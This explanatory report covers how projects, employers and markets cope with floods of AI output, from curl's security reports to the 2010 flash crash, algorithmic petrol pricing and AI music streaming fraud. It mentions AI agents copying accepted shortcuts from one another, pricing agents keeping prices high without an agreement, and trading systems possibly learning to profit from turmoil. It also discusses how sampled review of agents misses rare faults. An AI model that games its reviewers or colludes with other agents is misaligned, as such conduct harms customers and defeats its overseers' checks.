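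Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90% of earlier reports fell below the "high" level that still qualifies for private handling. Public reports let volunteers help assess and repair flaws, but they also give attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. In the week of Stenberg's update of 21 November 2026, curl received eight reports, none of which was a real vulnerability. One week of reports proves little, but it is more promising that volunteers were proposing fixes for the published problems.

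Even a sophisticated search creates this kind of work. At curl's request, an Anthropic service scanned the code and sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. By Stenberg's update of 14 November 2026, the project had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs. In early December the service sent 25 more, which the project put aside until after its next release.

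### Limiting outside contributions

Curl had automatic tests to screen proposed code changes, but not security reports. Chiang notes that about 200 test jobs must pass before anyone needs to look at a pull request. The tests kept pull requests manageable at the start of the year, but they cannot show whether a change is worthwhile or whether its author understands it. By October, AI-assisted changes had increased steeply and some contributors were sending long machine-written explanations. In response, the project limited each person to two open pull requests at a time, according to Stenberg's update of 24 October 2026.

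This limit, unlike an annual quota, frees a place as soon as the project has dealt with an earlier change, so someone with more good work only has to wait. It does not seem to have driven newcomers away. By Stenberg's update of 5 December 2026, curl had merged code from more authors in 2026 than in any previous year, and far more of them were first-time authors. He attributes part of the growth to the help and confidence that AI gives people. He now spends more of his time on review.

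GitHub has made such limits easier to impose. During 2026 it let projects restrict pull requests and bug reports to approved collaborators, and cap how many pull requests each outsider can have open. Since late October, projects have been able to exempt older accounts and people whose work they have merged before. Of 221 large or widely used projects on a list that Chiang consulted in November, 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accepted AI help on conditions such as disclosure. A ban gives reviewers a reason to reject obvious machine output, but otherwise it relies on contributors' honesty or on detection, as curl's failed declaration form did.

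*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two other projects, tldraw and Flue, that have gone further and refuse all outside pull requests, partly because AI wrote so many of them. The projects' own agents write the code instead. The AI SDK, a toolkit from the software company Vercel, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June. Agents sort and review them, and a person decides what to merge.

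Refusing outside contributions saves a project review time now, but a less obvious drawback is that it may have fewer experienced reviewers in a few years. The Godot Foundation, the organisation behind a popular game engine, explains in *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) that its reviewers put up with tedious work because they were teaching people who might later become reviewers. That reward disappears if a contributor just passes the comments to a model. Curl's experience is more encouraging, since five of its newcomers had each contributed at least ten commits by late November.

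These limits are also a weak defence against deliberate attacks. Chiang points out that in the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks, the malicious versions came from accounts that projects already trusted. Limits that exempt established contributors would not have stopped either attack.

### Job applications that no longer reveal ability

Recruiters look at GitHub profiles, so a contribution to a well-known project can help someone get a job. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), a maintainer, suspects that many people now use AI to find a project, invent a reason to improve it and send the result, without ever using the software. He offers this as a cynical guess.

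The evidence on written applications is stronger. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal. Before AI writing tools spread, a tailored proposal was a credible signal because tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. At that time, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250.

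Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market using data from before the tools existed, then simulated the same market with no information in the proposals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers could no longer recognise the better workers, who also found it harder to compete on price because their costs were higher. Profiles and ratings were a poor substitute for informative proposals, because the information in them explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

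Employers and workers together lost about 1% of the value they gained from the market, and the harm fell mainly on able workers. The total loss was surprisingly small because weaker workers cost less to hire and nobody spent time on proposals.

These hires are simulated rather than observed after ChatGPT's release. The simulation changes only the signal, which isolates its effect but gives employers no chance to adapt. Real employers could set a short paid test or watch a candidate work, which would probably recover some of the lost information but take more of their time than reading a proposal.

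### How many agents can one person supervise?

A manager who replaces some of this hiring with AI agents still has to check their work. There is no established figure for how many agents one person can supervise, but the arithmetic is simple:

agents per supervisor = hours available / (changes per agent × share inspected × hours per inspection).

Suppose a supervisor has six hours a day to review changes, each agent produces eight changes a day, and reading one carefully takes 15 minutes. The supervisor can oversee three agents if they read every change, or 30 if they read a random 10%.

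Sampling works fairly well against an agent that is often wrong. If one change in five is faulty and the supervisor recognises every fault, checking 10% of changes for ten working days has about an 83% chance of exposing the agent. By then it will have made about 16 faulty changes. The same sampling has only a 10% chance of catching a single disastrous change.

Inspecting the same share of everything therefore makes little sense. Suppose a review costs $25 and catches 80% of faults. It pays for itself when the chance of a fault is above about 3% if the fault would cost $1,000, or about 0.03% if it would cost $100,000. A company might review every change to its payment system but only a sample of changes to its help pages. This calculation is Bartolucci and Vivo's review threshold without congestion. Congestion would raise both percentages.

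Agents differ from employees in ways that affect inspection by sampling. When many agents run on the same model, a supervisor who finds a fault in one agent's work knows what to look for in the others'. But agents can copy an accepted shortcut from one another, as they did in Vaid's experiments, so a fault the supervisor misses may spread before the next inspection.

If internal checks fail, the company may lose customers, which gives its managers a reason to restore the checks. This incentive works best for faults that customers notice, such as repeated outages. A hidden security flaw does no damage until somebody exploits it, and some of the victims may not be customers. Customers with annual contracts may also take months to leave, and managers cannot tell from their departure which check failed. Many open-source projects have no sales to lose, although Stenberg notes that he and some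 colleagues sell support to clients who expect secure releases of curl.

Losses can curb waste more directly. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. That spending will reduce profit if the extra features bring in no revenue, even if every change works.

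## Records from financial, retail and content markets

Profit and loss can restrain activity that nobody inspects. Financial exchanges have relied on this with automated traders for decades, and shops and streaming services now do the same. Their records suggest that prices work well even with large numbers of automated actors, though this still needs testing. Prices seem to work badly when the actors are very fast or make the same mistakes, when demand is fake, or when the harm falls on people outside the transaction.

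### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the US futures and securities regulators reconstructed what happened, in places second by second, in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The blog Can Turtles Fly (2010) reproduces their summary.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market, and standing offers to buy the contract had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program set to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time." The sale took 20 minutes, while the same company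 had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second and rarely holds much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell 3% in four minutes.

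A simple calculation shows why a volume target was dangerous. Suppose other trading comes to B contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands m times before it reaches somebody who keeps it. The fund's sales per minute, s, settle where s = 0.09(B + ms), so

s = 0.09B/(1 − 0.09m).

If each contract changes hands once, the fund sells about 10% of B. If it changes hands five times, the fund sells 16%. Above about 11 times, the sales keep growing until something else stops them. The regulators did not measure this number, but they did find contracts passing rapidly between the same traders. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7%.

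At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still send and cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. The price steadied and began to rise. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so over the next six minutes, while prices were rising. The earlier fall therefore happened partly because a big seller was in a hurry and partly because too few buyers had time to react.

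In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts to examine who was buying. On the three days before the crash, about 15 high-frequency accounts generated 34% of the trading volume. But these accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on those days or the day of the crash, and the combined holdings of all short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000. During the fall, longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the intermediaries could absorb no more than a fifth of the difference.

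Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders' holdings responded to prices in much the same way during the fall as on the previous days. This weakens the popular explanation that trading programs malfunctioned. The programs apparently behaved as usual, which was adequate in ordinary conditions but not during the fall, when high volume had made the market look deeper than it was.

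### How the crash reached individual shares

Some traders bought cheap E-mini contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall in E-mini prices to the stock market. Many firms' stock-trading systems then paused automatically because prices had moved so far. Each pause was sensible, since the firm's staff had to check whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges might later cancel the trades. But when many firms paused at once, buyers disappeared while sell orders kept arriving. The exchange's five-second pause, by contrast, stopped trading for everyone at the same time.

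Some sell orders then met stub quotes, which are offers at absurd prices that dealers post only because they have to quote something. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, many of them for small investors who had standing orders to sell if the price dropped. The exchanges cancelled those trades, but someone who had sold at half the earlier price had no such remedy because the drop was below the 60% threshold.

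The market failed for about 20 minutes, and for a small share of trades, because sellers acted faster than buyers could assess what was going on. Volume was not the main difficulty, even though it rose nearly tenfold in falling stocks. About two billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### Pauses and price bands

American exchanges responded by introducing trading pauses for single stocks. The "limit up-limit down" plan later replaced the first version of these pauses (Moise and Flaherty, 2017). A computer calculates a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes, typically 5% either side. If the best price on one side of the market falls outside the band, traders have 15 seconds to bring it back. If they don't, trading stops for five minutes and resumes with an auction. Moise (2023) explains that the 15 seconds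 allow for momentary gaps in supply or demand, while the longer pause allows for real changes in value.

Whether trading pauses calm a market is difficult to measure, because they happen when something has already gone wrong. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, addressed this problem by using the Tokyo Stock Exchange's price limits, which are set in yen. A limit of ¥30, for example, allows a 3% move in a ¥1,000 share but only a 2% move in a ¥1,500 share, so trading in the second share is more likely to pause on the same news.

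In the raw data, shares were more volatile after a trading pause. But when Kasahara and Yamada used the yen limits to isolate the effect of the pause, they found that it reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31% and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Order records show that this happened because, during the pauses, traders placed orders against the direction of the move at prices good enough to shift the market, reversing about 14% of the move before trading resumed.

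These results come from 500 large companies between 2014 and 2021, and mostly from pauses at the 9 a.m. opening, when traders were reacting to overnight news, so they may not apply to a mid-afternoon collapse. The benefit was also smaller for volatile shares that had recently been falling, particularly when the whole market was down, which is when a regulator would most want it.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found less favourable results for the American scheme. Prices became more informative during a pause, but afterwards the market was more volatile and trading was harder. They compared pauses with similar price moves from before the rule existed, and Kasahara and Yamada object that markets may have changed in other ways between the two periods. Both findings could still be correct for their own exchange. A Tokyo pause ends as soon as new orders bring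 the price within the limit, and the median pause at the opening lasts three minutes. An American pause lasts five minutes even if buyers return at once.

A halt can also do harm before it starts. All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. An investor who may need cash and sees the index down 6.5% has a reason to sell immediately, and those sales push the index towards 7%. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect". According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the paper's data on E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020 fit the model. Volatility and trading volume both rose as the index approached the limit, and volatility rose faster the closer it got.

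The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* disagrees. It found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before market-wide halts, and that selling pressure eased once trading resumed. The federation represents the businesses that run the halts, so it has an interest in showing that they work. The evidence is also limited, because the American halt has been triggered only five times, four of them within ten days in March 2020.

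China's experience in 2016 is a clearer warning. China set its threshold at 5% in a market that was already more volatile than America's. The rule halted trading on two of its first four days, and China then scrapped it. Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. Hui Chen recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on the price level alone. That seems right, because a 7% fall can result from a market failure or from prices correctly reflecting terrible news.

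### Trading in batches

A pause slows trading only after prices have moved a long way. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose slowing trading slightly all the time. Exchanges would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them in one auction at a single price, instead of handling each order as it arrives.

Suppose ten equally fast firms see news that makes a $10.00 share worth $10.05, and one of them has a standing offer to sell at $10.01. That firm tries to withdraw its offer while the other nine try to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the seller has only a one-in-ten chance of withdrawing first. To cover its losses, it charges everyone more, including customers who know nothing about the news. If the exchange processes orders in batches instead, the seller has time to withdraw, and firms that still want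 the share must compete on price instead of speed.

E-mini records are consistent with this race. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders normally made 34% of the purchases that accepted a standing offer. They made 58% of such purchases for the last hundred contracts before the price rose, and 15% for the first hundred afterwards.

Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared Taiwan's 100 largest companies with Korean ones. After the switch, dealers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, and customers paid more to trade, except in less busy shares, where lower dealer costs or profits offset those losses. Prices did not become clearly more accurate. *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch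 Auction* (2022) instead attributes narrower spreads and more stable prices to continuous trading, but it was published by Citadel Securities, a large market maker that profits from fast trading. The pandemic was also beginning when Taiwan switched. Indriawan and colleagues reduced that problem by using the Korean comparison and later time windows, and their account is more convincing.

Trading volume rose after the switch. Exchanges earn money from volume, which helps explain why few have adopted batch trading, even if customers would benefit. Competition between exchanges doesn't correct this by itself.

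It is less clear that batch auctions would have prevented the 2010 crash. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that dealers would offer to trade larger amounts, which should make small flash crashes less likely. But the 2010 fall took 13 minutes, long enough for 7,800 auctions at ten a second, and a program that sold without regard to price could have kept selling in every auction. Batch auctions might have reduced the rapid reselling that set the pace of the fall, but people would still have needed longer than a tenth of a second to decide whether to buy.

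### When traders act alike

On 24 August 2015, many traders again pulled back at once, and extreme price moves triggered trading pauses in many exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the pauses to a surge in volume and a withdrawal of offers to trade. Trading was more likely to pause in funds that moved closely with the S&P 500.

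Regulators worry that AI could make such withdrawals more common. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also said a trading system might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to increase it. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that AI-driven funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed share funds took more than a year.

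Fast turnover does not prove that the funds buy and sell the same assets. These warnings are reasonable, but the crashes of 2010 and 2015 happened without modern AI, when many firms applied simple rules at the same moment. To measure the danger, a regulator would need to know how often firms' trades coincide in bad weeks, because models that differ on quiet days may still respond alike to a shock.

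### Pricing software at German petrol stations

A market can also work without interruption and still serve buyers poorly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no record showed which stations had bought it.

The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted at around the same time. This could mislabel a station that had only hired a keener manager. Struggling stations might also be more likely to buy software, so the researchers used adoption across the rest of a station's brand to predict whether it would adopt.

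Margins, the difference between the selling price and the wholesale cost, rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations that had a local competitor but did not rise at those without one. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one station adopted but rose by 28% if both did.

This pattern is evidence against the idea that the software merely predicted demand better, because better prediction should also have helped a station with no competitor. The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit the programs, or the people adjusting them, gradually learning that price cuts are unprofitable. The pattern resembles the laboratory markets in which pricing agents kept prices high without an agreement. But the study had no access to the software's inner workings, so the mechanism remains an inference.

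A station that charges too much no longer loses its customers to the one across the road, but no driver would have noticed this failure. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in that margin adds just over 2 cents. The pumps work, nobody queues and every sale goes through, so there are none of the usual signs of an overloaded institution.

Differences in pricing speed alone can have a similar effect. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studied five online retailers of allergy medicines, some of which could change prices every hour and others only once a week. A weekly seller has less reason to cut its price if a faster rival will beat it within the hour. The faster retailers charged less, but Brown and MacKay estimate that prices overall were about 5% higher than if all the retailers had set them at the same pace. This requires no collusion, and competition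 law does little to address it.

The law more easily reaches cases in which competitors share information. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and any such data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. Like trading pauses, this remedy relies on delay. In the laboratory, prices fell when agents could not see their rivals' prices, which suggests the remedy may help. It would not help with petrol stations, which display their current prices publicly.

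### AI-made music and fake listeners

Streaming services offer the best evidence that demand can filter large volumes of AI output. Deezer, a French service that detects and labels fully AI-made songs, received about 10,000 of them a day in January 2025 and about 50,000 a day in November, when they made up 34% of new uploads. These songs accounted for only about 0.5% of plays. Listeners could filter them out without reviewing each one, because ignoring a song takes no effort.

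Comparing AI-made songs' share of plays with their share of uploads overstates how well the market filters them out. Plays cover the whole catalogue, including decades of famous records, while uploads cover only new songs. Most new songs by people also attract few listeners, so the fair comparison would be with human songs uploaded in the same month. Deezer also keeps fully AI-made songs out of its automatic recommendations, so their low share of plays partly reflects the company's decision rather than listeners' taste. Taste may also be a weak guide to how a song was made. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people, 97% could not tell fully AI-made music from human work.

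Deezer judged up to 70% of the plays of these AI-made songs to be fraudulent, meaning that people used software to generate plays and collect royalties. Many uploaders were evidently not trying to please an audience. If the 70% figure is right, real listening to AI-made music made up only about 0.15% of all plays, rather than 0.5%.

A criminal case shows how AI can help streaming fraud by making it cheap to produce enough songs to hide the fake plays. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play AI-made songs. By their account, he once calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, those roughly 661,000 daily plays would bring in about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Spread over 100 songs, they would come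 to 6,600 plays a day for each song, enough to attract attention, but over 10,000 songs they would come to only 66 each.

The losses fall on other musicians. Services typically divide a fixed share of their revenue according to plays, so if fake plays add 5% to the total, everyone else's payment falls by nearly 5%. Subscribers pay the same and hear the same music, so they have no reason to complain. Deezer says it excludes plays it identifies as fraudulent from royalties, which restores the filter to the extent that it detects fake plays. But it then has to judge listeners instead of songs, and a program that plays music for hours looks much like a person who leaves music on in the background.

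### Reviews and agents that shop

Ratings in online shops have the same weakness. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through Facebook groups, usually by refunding the purchase. Ratings and sales rose quickly. After the sellers stopped recruiting, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that the fake reviews had misled many buyers. Amazon deleted many of these reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, by which time a seller could have made most of its sales.

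Each of these reviews cost the seller a product. AI can write the text for almost nothing, but it does not remove the cost of a real purchase. A shop that accepts reviews only from verified buyers therefore keeps part of the barrier to faking demand, provided that sellers cannot cheaply reimburse the buyers.

AI agents that buy on people's behalf could strengthen or weaken this feedback. An agent can read 3,000 reviews and notice that 200 of them appeared on the same day, which few shoppers would do. But some agents in the simulated marketplace were easy to deceive, and a seller who finds a trick that works on one popular model could win orders from everyone who shops with that model.

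Agents could also make ratings less informative. An agent that buys shoes for someone can report that they arrived on time, but it has no experience of wearing them. If it writes the review from the product description and the delivery record, the shop gains a verified rating that contains no information about quality. Returns and repeat purchases are better evidence as long as a person makes the decision, but when an agent reorders automatically, a repeat purchase may show only that nobody cancelled the order.
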